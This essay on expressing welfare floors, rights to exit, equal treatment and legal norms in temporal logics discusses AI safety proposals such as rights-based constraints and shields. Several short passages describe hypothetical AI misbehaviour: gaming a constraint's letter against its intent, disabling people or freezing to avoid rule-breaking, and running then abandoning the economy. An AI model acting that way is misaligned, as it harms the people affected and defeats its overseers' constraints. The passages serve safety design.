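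They also applied the index to household surveys from European Union countries for 1994 to 2001. When they weighted poor years by spell length instead of counting them equally, Spain's position improved by three places and the United Kingdom's worsened by two, while Portugal remained the poorest. They did not correct for measurement error or for spells already under way when the surveys began, so the new ranking mainly shows that the choice of measure matters.

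The European Union uses a window in its official statistic on persistent poverty. According to IZA World of Labor's *Poverty persistence and poverty dynamics*, a person counts as persistently poor if she is poor in a given year and was poor in at least two of the three years before. If the patterns of D and E ran over years instead of months, and neither household was poor beforehand, D would count as persistently poor in six of the twelve years and E in two.

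### Limits within a window and over a lifetime

Engineers of real-time systems call a rule of the form "at most *m* misses in any *K* consecutive attempts" a weakly-hard constraint. They use it for controllers that can tolerate an occasional late computation but not a cluster of them. With *m* = 4 and *K* = 12, no household may be below the floor for more than four months in any twelve consecutive months. E's year satisfies this constraint, but D's does not. The constraint is a safety property because any history in which five of twelve consecutive months are below the floor is a bad prefix.

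LTL can express the rule by forbidding every possible set of five months within the window, but there are 792 such sets. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator to STL that does the counting. `C^τ_I φ` means that φ holds for at least τ steps in the interval *I*. An upper limit on the months below is a lower limit on the other months, so the rule becomes

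```
G C^8_[0,11] (w ≥ 100)
```

where `w` is the household's income and 100 is the floor. Chen and colleagues state that neither STL nor any other temporal logic they know of can express such requirements. That is too strong for the discrete time steps they use. A twelve-month window contains 495 sets of eight months, and an ordinary STL formula can list them all and join them with "or". The practical advantage of the operator is still large, because their own main example has a window of 600,000 steps.

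That example is a standard for connecting small generators to the power grid, and its structure would suit a welfare floor. The voltage may never exceed twice its nominal peak. In any one minute it may exceed 1.7 times the peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total, and 1.3 times the peak for at most 16 milliseconds. The permitted time shrinks as the deviation grows. A floor with the same structure could be

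```
G( w ≥ 50  ∧  C^11_[0,11] (w ≥ 80)  ∧  C^8_[0,11] (w ≥ 100) )
```

which means that income never falls below 50, falls below 80 in at most one month of any twelve, and falls below 100 in at most four.

A limit on the total over a whole lifetime needs no window. The formula `¬F(below ∧ X F(below ∧ X F below))` allows a household at most two months below the floor in its lifetime. This too is a safety property. Once the household has used both months, any further month below the floor breaks the rule, so the floor becomes absolute. A moving window, in contrast, renews the allowance as old months drop out of it.

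### Recovery that lasts

D's difficulty is that its recoveries do not last. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose a formula for this, with self-driving cars that occasionally drift out of their lane as one of their motivating examples. A car should return to the lane quickly and then stay in it. For any requirement φ, they define

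```
R = ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ
```

In words, φ may be false at first, but it becomes true within α steps and then stays true for at least β steps.

The method measures the result with two numbers, α minus the time taken to recover and the time the recovery lasts minus β. Let φ be "not below the floor" and let α and β both be 3. D recovers after two months and falls back after one, so its pair is (1, −2). E recovers after four months and then stays above the floor for the eight months left in the record, so its pair is (−1, 5). Each household fails half of the requirement. Neither pair is better in both respects, and the method leaves such pairs unranked by design. E's 5 may be an underestimate, because the record ends while E is still above the floor.

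The more familiar formula `F[0,α] G[0,β) φ` is weaker than *R*. Suppose a household is below the floor, recovers for one month, falls back for one month and then recovers for good. With α = β = 3, the familiar formula is true because a lasting recovery begins within three months, but *R* is false because it requires the first recovery to last three months.

A drafter who wants the requirement to apply after every breach should write `G(¬φ → R)`. Chen and colleagues suggest `G R`, but if β is 2 or more, that formula rules out any new breach. In the last month before a new breach, φ is true but does not stay true for β steps, so `R` is already false.

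The rule `G(¬φ → R)` also limits the total time a household spends below the floor. Each spell below the floor lasts at most α months, and at least β good months follow it, so the long-run share of time below is at most α/(α + β). With α = 2 and β = 4 this limit is one third, whereas the two-month floor alone permits two thirds.

Speed of recovery and durability can conflict. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that steers sharply back into its lane, overshoots and leaves it again, and another that returns slowly but stays. The paper's controller computes all the plans that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in the other, and a separate rule picks one. A welfare office with a fixed budget might face a similar choice between an immediate one-off payment and slower support that lasts.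 The formula sets minimum standards for speed and durability but does not determine how to trade one against the other above those minimums.

### Robustness and the worst-off person

STL computes robustness from a few rules:

```
ρ(w ≥ c)    = w − c
ρ(¬φ)       = −ρ(φ)
ρ(φ ∧ ψ)    = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
ρ(G_I φ)    = the smallest value of ρ(φ) in the interval I
ρ(F_I φ)    = the largest value of ρ(φ) in the interval I
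```

Consider three people with a floor of 100 and the guarantee that each of them has at least 100 in each of four months.

| Person | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 140 | 160 | 155 | 40 |
| B | 110 | 105 | 120 | 108 | 5 |
| C | 104 | 97 | 92 | 101 | −8 |

The guarantee applies "and" across people and "always" across months, and both operators take the smallest value. Its robustness is therefore −8, the margin of the worst-off person in her worst month. Making A better off would not raise this number, which suits a guarantee to each individual.

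But the number reflects only C's shortfall. If B's income fell to 93 in all four months, the robustness would still be −8, although two people would be below the floor instead of one. A program that maximises robustness would raise C's income in month 3 first. If it could not do so, perhaps because C cannot be reached that month, preventing B's fall would not increase robustness. One remedy is to compare the next-worst margins whenever the worst are equal. Another is to add up all the shortfalls, without letting anyone's surplus offset them.

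In their paper on cumulative time, Chen and colleagues note that standard robustness has the same weakness over time, since it does not distinguish a single glitch from repeated violations. Earlier researchers replaced the smallest and largest values with sums or averages, which in some cases restricts how a formula may use negation. Chen and colleagues keep the standard rules and define the robustness of `C^τ_I φ` as the τ-th largest margin in the interval. For the household whose income over six months was 120, 90, 80, 105, 95 and 110, requiring at least four adequate months gives a robustness of −5, because the fourth-largest income, 95, is 5 below the threshold. The two-month floor had a robustness of +5 on the same record.

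Robustness is useful when the data contain errors. Chen and colleagues prove that a formula keeps its truth value if every margin changes by less than the absolute value of the robustness. In the table, the guarantee would remain violated as long as every recorded income differed from the true figure by less than 8. If the robustness is zero, the formula may be true or false. Margins must also share a common scale to be compared, so a formula that combines income with calories needs a rule for converting one margin into the other.

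### What LTL and finite automata cannot count

Pierre Wolper proved in the early 1980s that LTL cannot express some simple rules about counting. One such rule is that the office must pay in months 1, 3, 5 and so on, and may either pay or not pay in the other months. Let tₙ be the trace on which the office pays for *n* months, misses one month and then pays forever. The missed month is month *n* + 1, so the rule holds on tₙ exactly when *n* is odd. But an LTL formula that contains the operator X *m* times has the same truth value on every tₙ with *n* > *m*, so no LTL formula can express the rule.

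The proof of that last claim builds the formula up from its parts. `paid` is true at the start of each of these traces, and "and" and "not" cannot introduce a difference. The value of `X f` on tₙ is the value of `f` on tₙ₋₁, and `f` contains one X fewer. For `f U g`, compare tₙ₊₁ with tₙ, on which `f` and `g` already have the same values:

- If `g` is true, `f U g` is true on both traces.
- If `f` and `g` are both false, `f U g` is false on both.
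- If only `f` is true, the value of `f U g` on tₙ₊₁ is its value one month later, and the trace that starts one month later is tₙ.

In practice, a calendar solves the problem. If each state includes a proposition `odd` that is true in odd-numbered months, the rule is `G(odd → paid)`. A finite automaton can also track odd and even months without a calendar. The properties of infinite traces that finite automata can recognise are called ω-regular, and they include everything LTL can express.

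A rule about a running share goes beyond even these. The rule "at every month, the household has been below the floor for at most 10 per cent of the time so far" is a safety property, because the first month in which the share exceeds 10 per cent completes a bad prefix. But it is not ω-regular. After 9*j* good months, the household can spend exactly *j* months in a row below the floor before the share exceeds 10 per cent. Suppose a deterministic automaton with finitely many states could check the rule. Then for some *j* < *i*, it would be in the same state after 9*j* good months as after 9*i*. If *i* months below the floor follow, and only good months after that, the automaton must accept both sequences or reject both. But only the sequence that starts with 9*i* good months satisfies the rule.

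A program with an ordinary integer counter can check the rule easily. It adds 1 for each good month, subtracts 9 for each month below the floor, and reports a violation when the total becomes negative. The rule is harder to check with methods that need a finite list of states, because the counter can grow without limit. That growth is also a defect in the guarantee, since after thirty good years the office could leave a household below the floor for 40 months in a row. Capping the counter at 18 solves both problems. The capped rule has finitely many states, implies the original rule, and never permits more than two consecutive months below the floor.

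Dropping the words "so far" gives a much weaker guarantee. Under the rule "in the long run, the household is below the floor at most 10 per cent of the time", any finite history can still lead to the rule being kept or broken. The share of months below the floor tends to zero if all later months are at or above it, and to one if they are all below. The rule is therefore a liveness property, and so is its negation. Even a whole life spent below the floor would not show that the office had broken the rule.

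### Safety and liveness for quantities

An office may prefer to report a quantity, such as the longest or average wait, instead of a verdict. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends safety and liveness to functions that assign a value to each trace, and classifies them by which claims about the final value a finite record can refute. A quantity is safe if every false claim that its value is at least *v* can be refuted by some finite history, after which even the best continuation gives a value below *v*. It is live if some false claim of this kind can never be refuted. It is co-safe if every false claim that its value is at most *v* can be refuted by some finite history.

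| Quantity | Can a finite record refute a false "at least *v*"? | Can it refute a false "at most *v*"? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest monthly income | yes | no |
| Longest spell below the floor | no | yes |
| Long-run average wait for a remedy | no | no |
| Discounted number of months below | yes | yes |

The k-step floor is the claim that the longest spell is at most *k*, so a finite record can prove that it was violated. More generally, Boker and colleagues prove that when any two values can be compared, a quantity is safe exactly when "the value is at least *v*" is an ordinary safety property for every *v*. The longest spell meets this condition if we rank shorter spells higher.

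Henzinger and colleagues point out that the average response time can be infinite even if every request receives a response. If an office remedies the first harm after one month, the second after two, the third after three and so on, the right to a remedy, `G(harm → F remedy)`, holds even though the average wait grows without limit.

Discounting makes a quantity easy to monitor because it limits how much later months can change the total. Suppose we add up the months a household spends below the floor, giving the first month overall a weight of 1 and each later month 0.9 times the weight of the month before. The total over an infinite life is then at most 10, and after 44 months all later months together can add less than 0.1. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor with finitely many states can track quantities that are both safe and co-safe to any desired precision. The moral drawback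 of discounting is that it gives late hardship very little weight. Under the same weights, a household that falls below the floor after ten years and never recovers adds less than 0.0001 to its total.

### Quantifying over people

Each of these formulas covers a single household, so a fixed population needs a conjunction with one copy per household. A monthly poverty rate could not replace this conjunction, because in the household example the rate is always one third, whichever household is below the floor. The index by Bossert and colleagues, averaged over the three households for a year, is 1/3 if they take turns being below the floor and 4 if the same household is always below it. Bossert and colleagues therefore combine each person's periods first and then average across people.

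A real welfare office also serves people who have not yet been born or have not yet applied. No finite conjunction can name them all in advance. First-order temporal logic adds variables for individuals and the quantifier ∀, "for all", to the temporal operators. A two-month floor for an open population is

```
G ∀x (registered(x) ∧ below(x) → F≤2 ¬below(x))
```

The position of the quantifier matters because later arrivals would have no protection if the formula began with `∀x` and *x* ranged only over the people registered today. The `registered` condition means that the formula does not protect someone whom the office never registers. It does protect someone who is below the floor while registered, even if the office then removes her from the register.

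A program can easily check a finite record against this formula by starting a new counter whenever someone registers. But no algorithm can decide, for every first-order temporal formula, whether some trace satisfies it. Scarcity is a more immediate limit. An office that can support two households a month can keep the two-month floor for six households by rotating them in pairs, but if a seventh registers and stays, no schedule can keep it for all seven.

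## Rights that depend on more than one possible history

An LTL or STL formula is true or false of one trace at a time. This works well for rights against interference, and two proposals for making AI systems safe rely mainly on such rights. Other rights, such as the right to leave a scheme or to receive equal treatment, depend on what else could have happened, which a single trace does not record.

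### Negative rights as constraints on AI systems

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that civilian AI systems pursue their goals only within the limits of negative human rights, such as the rights to life and property. A robot told only to keep a house clean could succeed by eliminating the inhabitants, so its goal needs a constraint. They leave out positive rights partly because the state is the natural provider of things like pensions and health care, and requiring every AI system to supply them makes no sense. They also expect governments to agree more easily on negative rights, since even authoritarian ones would not want machines violating rights on their own initiative.

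Negative rights also suit temporal formulas. A system can usually respect them all at once by doing nothing, as with Nozick's natural rights. A shield can therefore enforce bans on the system's own acts, such as `G ¬harmC`, without having to find any resources. The exceptions are systems that cannot safely stop, such as a car at speed.

Bajgar and Horenovsky give formulas only a small role. They propose that an act respects human rights if a particular court-like body would judge that it does, and that AI systems should learn to predict those judgments. A formula may be enough to ensure compliance with a right even though it may not capture the right's full meaning. For example, a machine that keeps a minimum distance from people cannot hit them, though the rule also forbids many harmless movements. Most human rights are harder to write down because courts weigh them against one another case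 by case, as they do with free speech and privacy. Courts cannot weigh the right not to be tortured against other rights, so `G ¬torture` is close to existing law.

Almost every act carries some risk of violating a right, so a system that tolerated no risk could do nothing. Bajgar and Horenovsky would block plans whose risk exceeds a very low threshold and penalise the rest in proportion to their risk. They set the penalty for a violation at R/*p*, where R is the most reward the system can earn from its task and *p* is the minimum probability with which it should respect the right. This looks like a mistake, because with *p* = 0.999 the penalty is barely more than R, and a plan that earns R with a 50 per cent risk of a violation would still be worthwhile. Dividing by 1 − *p* instead gives a penalty of 1,000 R, so any plan with a risk above 0.1 per cent scores worse than doing nothing, if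 doing nothing scores zero.

D'Alessandro (2024) points out in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that a threshold alone also gives no way to choose between two prohibited acts. If a system must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, the choice matters greatly, but both exceed any reasonable threshold. A plain temporal formula would not rank them because it is false either way, but a penalty that rises with severity would.

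D'Alessandro also argues that rules against harm can be dangerous. Almost any act slightly changes who is born later, and so helps to cause the harms in those people's lives. If causing harm counts far more than conferring benefits or allowing harm, the best course may be to do as little as possible. A system that reasoned this way might even disable people now to avoid breaking its rules more often later. A shield that enforces `G ¬harm` would block that first harm, however many later ones it might prevent, but the shield would not stop the system from doing nothing.

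Bajgar and Horenovsky raise an objection that applies directly to shields. A system that is trained only on its main task and sometimes blocked by a separate component has an incentive to look for plans that satisfy the constraint as written but violate its intent. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore want respect for rights to be part of the system's own goal.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

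In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple (davidad) goes further and suggests that a modest set of constraints may be enough to prevent a catastrophe, which he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. As *Safety first* quotes it, the hypothesis is that there is a set of human-understandable features of finite trajectories, each with a value of zero or less. Under the hypothesis, humanity is very likely to be safe if all of these values are near zero, and existing science makes it feasible to bring them all to zero. In STL, such a feature could be a formula's robustness with every positive value replaced by zero.

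Dalrymple uses an analogy to explain why this might be easier than specifying everything people value. As Kolly and Segerie report it in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, a person who knows nothing about music can still be confident that her hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. Dalrymple's candidate for the equivalent limit is respect for boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. He called this his "current best hope" in a comment on *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*. Such a limit would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

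davidad also wants the constraints to guarantee some good things, for instance that everyone has enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. This is a welfare floor, so his proposal is not limited to negative rights.

A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* objects that no finite list of rules would ensure safety. An AI could run the whole economy until people had forgotten how to, and then stop, which would kill them without crossing anyone's boundary. The reply in the same discussion is that breaking a promise to support people is a kind of theft. This adds a positive duty, roughly `G(promised → support)`, to the ban on crossing boundaries. The example is therefore a good argument against relying on boundaries alone, but it does not prove that every finite list fails. Dalrymple hopes to find constraints that are safe for a few weeks,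 and Kolly and Segerie raise the more practical worry that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

Dalrymple later led a research programme based on these ideas at ARIA, a British research funding agency. ARIA (2025) explains that the programme dropped a planned machine-learning research team because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has since shifted its applied work towards cybersecurity. Neither decision tests the hypothesis. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* still lists how to express safety-relevant specifications as a research question.

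### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished four things that lawyers call rights. Suppose household C belongs to a support scheme and may leave by giving notice.

| Type | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The office must not enter C's home. | On every possible trace, the office does not enter. |
| Immunity | The office cannot end C's membership by its own decision. | On every possible trace, C's membership continues until she gives notice. |
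| Liberty | C has no duty to stay. | Leaving would break no rule, even if she never leaves. |
| Power | C can end her membership by giving notice. | She could give effective notice, even if she never does. |

LTL works well for claims and immunities. "The office cannot do this" means that the office never does it on any trace the system can produce, so a designer can write the immunity as `G(memberC ∧ ¬noticeC → X memberC)` and check that every trace satisfies it.

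Liberties and powers concern options that C may never use. A compliance specification represents a liberty only by not forbidding anything, so it cannot distinguish a liberty to leave from rules that don't cover leaving. Deontic logics have a permission operator for this purpose. For the power, a designer could write `G(noticeC → X ¬memberC)`, which means notice always takes effect the following month. But an office that stopped C from ever giving notice would also satisfy this formula.

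### Why LTL cannot express a standing right to exit

Branching-time logics describe the tree of possible futures from each state. In computation tree logic (CTL), A means "on every continuation" and E means "on some continuation". The formula `AG EF exitC` means that, whatever has happened so far, some continuation leads to C's exit.

No LTL formula is equivalent to `AG EF exitC`, which requires that C always have some possible future in which C exits. Consider a system in which C starts inside the scheme and each month either stays or leaves, and cannot return after leaving. This system satisfies `AG EF exitC`. Now remove the option to leave. The only remaining trace is the one on which C stays forever, and the original system could produce that trace too. A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its traces do, so the new system satisfies every LTL formula that the original did, but it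 violates `AG EF exitC`.

A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to `AG EF exitC`. The original system would satisfy φ, so φ would be true of the trace on which C stays forever. The reduced system would then also satisfy φ, even though C can never leave it, which contradicts the assumed equivalence.

The proof uses nothing specific to LTL, so it applies to any requirement that each trace satisfies or violates on its own, including requirements written in STL. The obvious substitute, `F exitC`, is too strong because it requires C to leave. Evidence from records has the same problem, since a record of C's ten years in the scheme does not show whether she could have left.

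### Leaving with and without the office's cooperation

`EF exitC` is true even if C can leave only with the office's approval, because on some continuation the office approves. A right to leave usually means more than this. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express it with an operator for what a person or group can bring about:

```
AG ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ F exitC
```

This formula means that at every reachable state, C has a strategy that guarantees her exit, whatever anyone else does. If the office can leave her request pending forever, `EF exitC` is true and `⟨⟨C⟩⟩ F exitC` is false. If every request takes effect automatically after two months, both are true.

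The difference also matters when several people want to leave. Suppose a scheme will release only one of its three members. At the start, `EF exit` is true for each of them, although they cannot all leave. If each member can instead force her own exit whatever the others do, all three can leave, since each one's strategy works even when the others follow theirs.

Leaving may also put C below the welfare floor. In ATL*, an extension of ATL, `⟨⟨C⟩⟩(F exitC ∧ G ¬belowC)` means that C can ensure that she eventually leaves and is never below the floor. Unlike the right to leave, this right may require somebody to provide her with income.

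Basic ATL assumes that C knows the current state. Suppose one of two counters handles her case, she cannot find out which, and a request at the wrong counter cancels her right to leave. One of the two requests would always work, so `⟨⟨C⟩⟩ F exitC` is true, but she cannot reliably choose the right one. Versions of ATL with incomplete information require strategies to depend only on what the person can observe.

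### Equal treatment

Suppose a right requires that C would have received the same decision if her ethnicity had been different. This compares two histories. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements on a whole set of traces. HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over traces and labels each proposition with the trace it refers to. Equal treatment can then be written as

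```
∀π ∀π'. (supportC_π ↔ supportC_π') W (facts_π ≠ facts_π')
```

where `facts` stands for everything the office may take into account, which excludes ethnicity. In words, for any two possible histories, the decisions about C agree in every month before the first in which the permitted facts differ.

LTL cannot express equal treatment, as three programs show. One supports every applicant, another refuses every applicant, and a third supports one ethnic group and refuses the other. Every trace of the third program is also a trace of one of the others, so any LTL formula that the two fair programs satisfy also holds for the discriminatory one. *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) notes that even branching-time logics such as CTL cannot express comparisons of this kind. Its typical example is noninterference, a security policy under which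 secret data must not affect what the public can see. Equal treatment has the same structure, with ethnicity in place of the secret data.

The operator W ("unless") matters here because a discriminatory decision can itself change the facts. Suppose the office refuses C in January because of her ethnicity, and by February the refusal has reduced her recorded income. The version with W is false because the decisions already differed in January, before the facts did. If a drafter instead wrote "if the facts are always the same, the decisions are always the same", that version would be true despite the discrimination, because the facts did not stay the same.

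The choice of permitted facts matters as much as the logic. If `facts` includes C's postcode, the formula allows a program to refuse everyone in a neighbourhood where most residents belong to one ethnic group. Leaving the postcode out prevents this, but also stops the program from using postcodes for legitimate reasons such as local rents. The formula compares two runs of a program with different entries for ethnicity. This is narrower than asking how C's life would have gone had she belonged to another group, and it differs from group-fairness measures, which compare approval rates between groups.

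### No worse off than without the system

Counterfactual harm compares what happens to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a model includes histories with the allocation system (`on`) and without it (`off`), and `events` stands for outside events that the system cannot affect, such as droughts. The guarantee that the system never puts C below the floor when she would otherwise have been above it is

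```
∀π ∀π'. (on_π ∧ off_π') →
        ((belowC_π → belowC_π') W (events_π ≠ events_π'))
```

For as long as outside events are the same in both histories, C is below the floor with the system only in months when she would also be below it without the system.

Dalrymple's example of a floor, the previous standard of living, compares C with her own past, so a single trace can settle whether it is met once the earlier level is recorded. A guarantee that C will be no worse off than she would have been without the system can give the opposite result. If a drought makes everyone poorer, a system that did nothing wrong still breaks the guarantee based on the past. If the economy would have doubled everyone's income, a system that takes all the growth for itself satisfies that guarantee but leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. Dalrymple adds in a footnote that, for an initial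 period, the score would count only the effects of the system's own actions compared with what would otherwise have happened. That turns his features of single trajectories into comparisons between histories.

A counterfactual guarantee can also protect an unfair starting point. In the household example, suppose the office always supported A and B before the system was introduced. Strict rotation puts A below the floor every third month, so A is worse off in those months than without the system. Because the budget is fixed, the office can satisfy the counterfactual guarantee for both A and B only by supporting them every month, which breaks C's two-month floor.

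The formula also permits some wrongs. If the system takes C's savings on the day a flood would have destroyed them, she is below the floor in both histories, so the guarantee holds. A separate negative right, `G ¬takeC`, would forbid the theft.

Changing the second quantifier to ∃, and requiring the matching history to be one without the system, weakens the guarantee. Each history with the system then needs only one history without it in which C does at least as badly. If the old office sometimes lost applications at random, every history with the new system could be matched with one in which the office lost C's application.

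### Deciding and synthesising hyperproperties

A designer may first want to know whether any set of traces satisfies a formula. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) proves that no algorithm can decide this for every HyperLTL formula. Algorithms exist for formulas in which every ∃ quantifier comes before every ∀ quantifier. For formulas with a bounded number of quantifiers, all of one kind, the problem is in the same complexity class as for LTL. Both formulas above have two quantifiers, both ∀, so a designer can check whether they are consistent.

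Building a program that satisfies such a formula is harder. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for every HyperLTL formula, and *Program Repair for Hyperproperties* (2021) notes that two ∀ quantifiers are enough to cause this difficulty in general. An algorithm can still handle the "linear" class of ∀ formulas, which corresponds to algorithmically solvable problems in which separate components must act on different information. Equal treatment on its own is a simple problem of this type, because a designer can build a program that never receives the applicant's ethnicity. For other ∀ formulas, Finkbeiner and colleagues give a procedure that searches, up to a size limit, for a program or a proof that none exists. It worked on small examples, but when it finds neither, the question remains open.

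A formula that begins ∀π ∃π' requires another approach. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) treats it as a game in which one player builds the history π step by step and the second responds by building π'. The formula holds if the second player has a winning strategy. For the weaker version of counterfactual harm, the second player would build, as events unfold, a history in which the system is absent.

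When the designer has a finite-state model of the system to be controlled, an algorithm can always decide whether a controller exists, as Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021) prove in *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties*. For example, if controllers can only remove options from the model, there are finitely many of them, and a program can check each one against the formula. A shield with a complete finite model is close to this case, though the number of candidates can be enormous.

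### Turning the right to exit into a safety property

A known model also lets a designer turn the right to exit into an ordinary safety property. The designer computes in advance the states from which C can force her exit:

1. Start with the states in which C has already left.
2. Add every state in which C has an action that leads into the set next month, whatever the office does and whatever else happens.
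3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

Suppose the scheme has four states, in which C is a member, under notice, bound by a contract, or out. A member who gives notice is under notice the next month and out the month after. If she does not give notice, the office may bind her by a contract, which lasts until the office chooses to release her. The computation starts with "out", then adds "under notice", then "member". It never adds "bound by a contract", because the office can refuse to release her. `EF exitC` is true in all four states, including "bound by a contract", because the office might release her.

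The designer then labels the first three states with a new proposition, `canExitC`, and requires `G canExitC`. This is a safety property, and a shield can enforce it by preventing the office from binding C by contract. In larger models, the shield also has to avoid states from which outside events could later push C out of the labeled states, which requires computing a winning region.

A similar method works for comparisons between histories. To enforce equal treatment, a shield can run the decision program a second time with the applicant's ethnicity changed and compare the results. Both runs must start from the same internal state, and the designer has to decide what happens if the results differ, since supporting the applicant in both runs and refusing in both would each be equal treatment. For counterfactual harm, the shield can simulate the old policy alongside the real system, using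 the same outside events. If the old policy is deterministic, "C is below the floor only when she is also below it in the simulation" becomes a safety property of the combined record. The accuracy of this check depends on the simulation, and nobody can observe what would have happened to C under the old policy.

The method for exit requires a finite model that includes everything the office and the outside world might do, and lists only actions that C can actually take. If the notice form exists only in a language she cannot read, the model should not include it as an option. The designer must also recompute the labels whenever the rules change. If the office quietly stops accepting notices and nobody tries to give one, a shield with the old labels will still evaluate `G canExitC` as true.

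## Attempts to translate legal and moral norms into temporal logic

Laws and moral codes contain permissions and exceptions, as well as duties that arise only after someone has broken another duty. LTL has no symbols for these, and researchers have disagreed about whether it can represent such norms at all.

### A fictional privacy act

The dispute centres on one example. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, invented a privacy act whose sections have the same logical structure as clauses in Australian privacy law:

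1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time and later destroys the personal information unread. Under section 2, destroying the personal information excuses its collection. But the company never had permission to collect it, so section 3 still prohibited the company from collecting medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all considered collecting the medical information illegal. He called this a "pseudo empirical validation", because only a court or a similar body could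 settle what a real act means.

To write the act in LTL, he read "forbidden" as "always not" and "permitted" as "eventually". The second reading follows from the first, because deontic logic usually treats permission as the absence of prohibition, and the negation of `G ¬A` is `F A`.

Section 2 causes trouble straight away. "If A is forbidden and A happens, then B is required" would begin with `G ¬A ∧ A`, which is a contradiction, so the duty to destroy the data would never arise. Governatori therefore added an operator, ⊗. The formula `φ ⊗ ψ` means that either φ always holds, or φ fails at some step and ψ holds at that step or later. His version of the act is:

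```
N1:  ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
N2:  C → F A
N3:  G ¬A → G ¬D
N4:  F A → F D
```

In the company's trace, A and D are true at the first step, B is true at the second, and C is never true. N1 holds because B follows A. N2 holds because there is no court order. N3 holds because A happens, which makes N3's condition false, and N4 holds because A and D both happen. According to the formulas, the company complied with the act, which contradicts the lawyers' verdict.

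Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation is at fault, not LTL. `F A` means that A will happen, not that A is allowed. This mistake also makes the formulas too strict. N2 requires anyone with a court order to use it. N4 is false for a company that illegally collects personal information, destroys it unread and never touches medical information, although Governatori's own analysis counts that company as compliant to a lesser degree.

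Alechina and colleagues then sorted all traces into three classes using ordinary LTL:

```
Fully compliant:   G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D))
Weakly compliant:  F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G(¬C ∧ A → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
Violating:         F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))
```

Every trace belongs to exactly one class. In a trace that is not violating, nobody collects medical information without a court order, and a destruction follows every illegal collection of personal information. Such a trace is weakly compliant if it contains an illegal collection of personal information and fully compliant if it contains none. The company's trace is violating because D is true and C is false at the first step.

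The formulas set no deadline for destroying the data, so no finite record could prove that a company had failed to destroy it. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would have a time limit. They also suggest replacing B with `¬read U destroyed`, which means that nobody reads the data before someone destroys it. This formula is closer to section 2, and a finite record can prove that someone violated it by reading the data.

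Governatori had already conceded that his argument defeats only one formalisation. He still objected that a person must first work out which traces break the law, so formulas based on the results would add nothing. This objection has some force, because a human reader replaced the phrase "permission to collect personal information" with C in the three formulas. If parliament added consent as a second ground for collecting personal information, section 3 would cover it automatically, but someone would have to find and change every C in the formulas. The objection is weaker against using LTL to check compliance, since a program can apply the formulas to any number of traces that nobody considered when writing them.

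### Being obliged and complying

Neufeld and colleagues settled part of the dispute by distinguishing whether an LTL formula can represent an obligation itself from whether it can single out the traces that comply with that obligation.

They prove that the answer to the first question is no, as long as at least one trace complies with some obligation. Suppose a formula `Ob` stood for "supporting C is obligatory when C is destitute" and was true of exactly the traces that comply. Its negation, `¬Ob`, should then stand for "supporting C is not obligatory when C is destitute", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace complies with it, and `¬Ob` would be true of every trace. Any trace that complies with the obligation would then make both `Ob` and `¬Ob` true, which is impossible.

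This proof depends on requiring that truth match compliance for the negated formula too. Without that requirement, an ordinary LTL formula passes the test. The proof uses no temporal operators, so it also applies to STL and any other logic in which each trace satisfies exactly one of a formula and its negation. It does not limit which sets of traces LTL can describe.

For the second question, Neufeld and colleagues use compliance specifications, such as `G(q → p)` for the norm that *p* is obligatory whenever *q* holds. A permission needs no separate formula and appears only as an exception that narrows the condition of an obligation. If *p* is normally obligatory but may be omitted when *r* holds, the specification is `G(¬r → p)`. Section 1 of the privacy act becomes `G(¬C → ¬A)`, which does not require anyone with a court order to collect anything.

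Legal reasoning is defeasible, which means that a conclusion may have to be withdrawn in light of new information. For example, a court order can override the rule "Do not collect personal information." LTL doesn't allow this, because adding a formula to a specification can exclude traces but never readmit them. Adding an exception therefore requires rewriting the original formula, whereas a legislator can pass an exception without changing the old section.

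### Computing the formula from the norms

Neufeld and colleagues also give an algorithm that does this rewriting, which answers much of Governatori's objection. A person writes the norms in a defeasible deontic logic, including exceptions and a ranking that determines which norm prevails in a conflict. The algorithm then:

1. lists every combination of true and false atomic propositions;
2. uses a theorem prover to find which obligations are in force in each combination;
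3. marks the combination as a bad state if any of those obligations is not met;
4. outputs a formula that requires the system never to enter a bad state.

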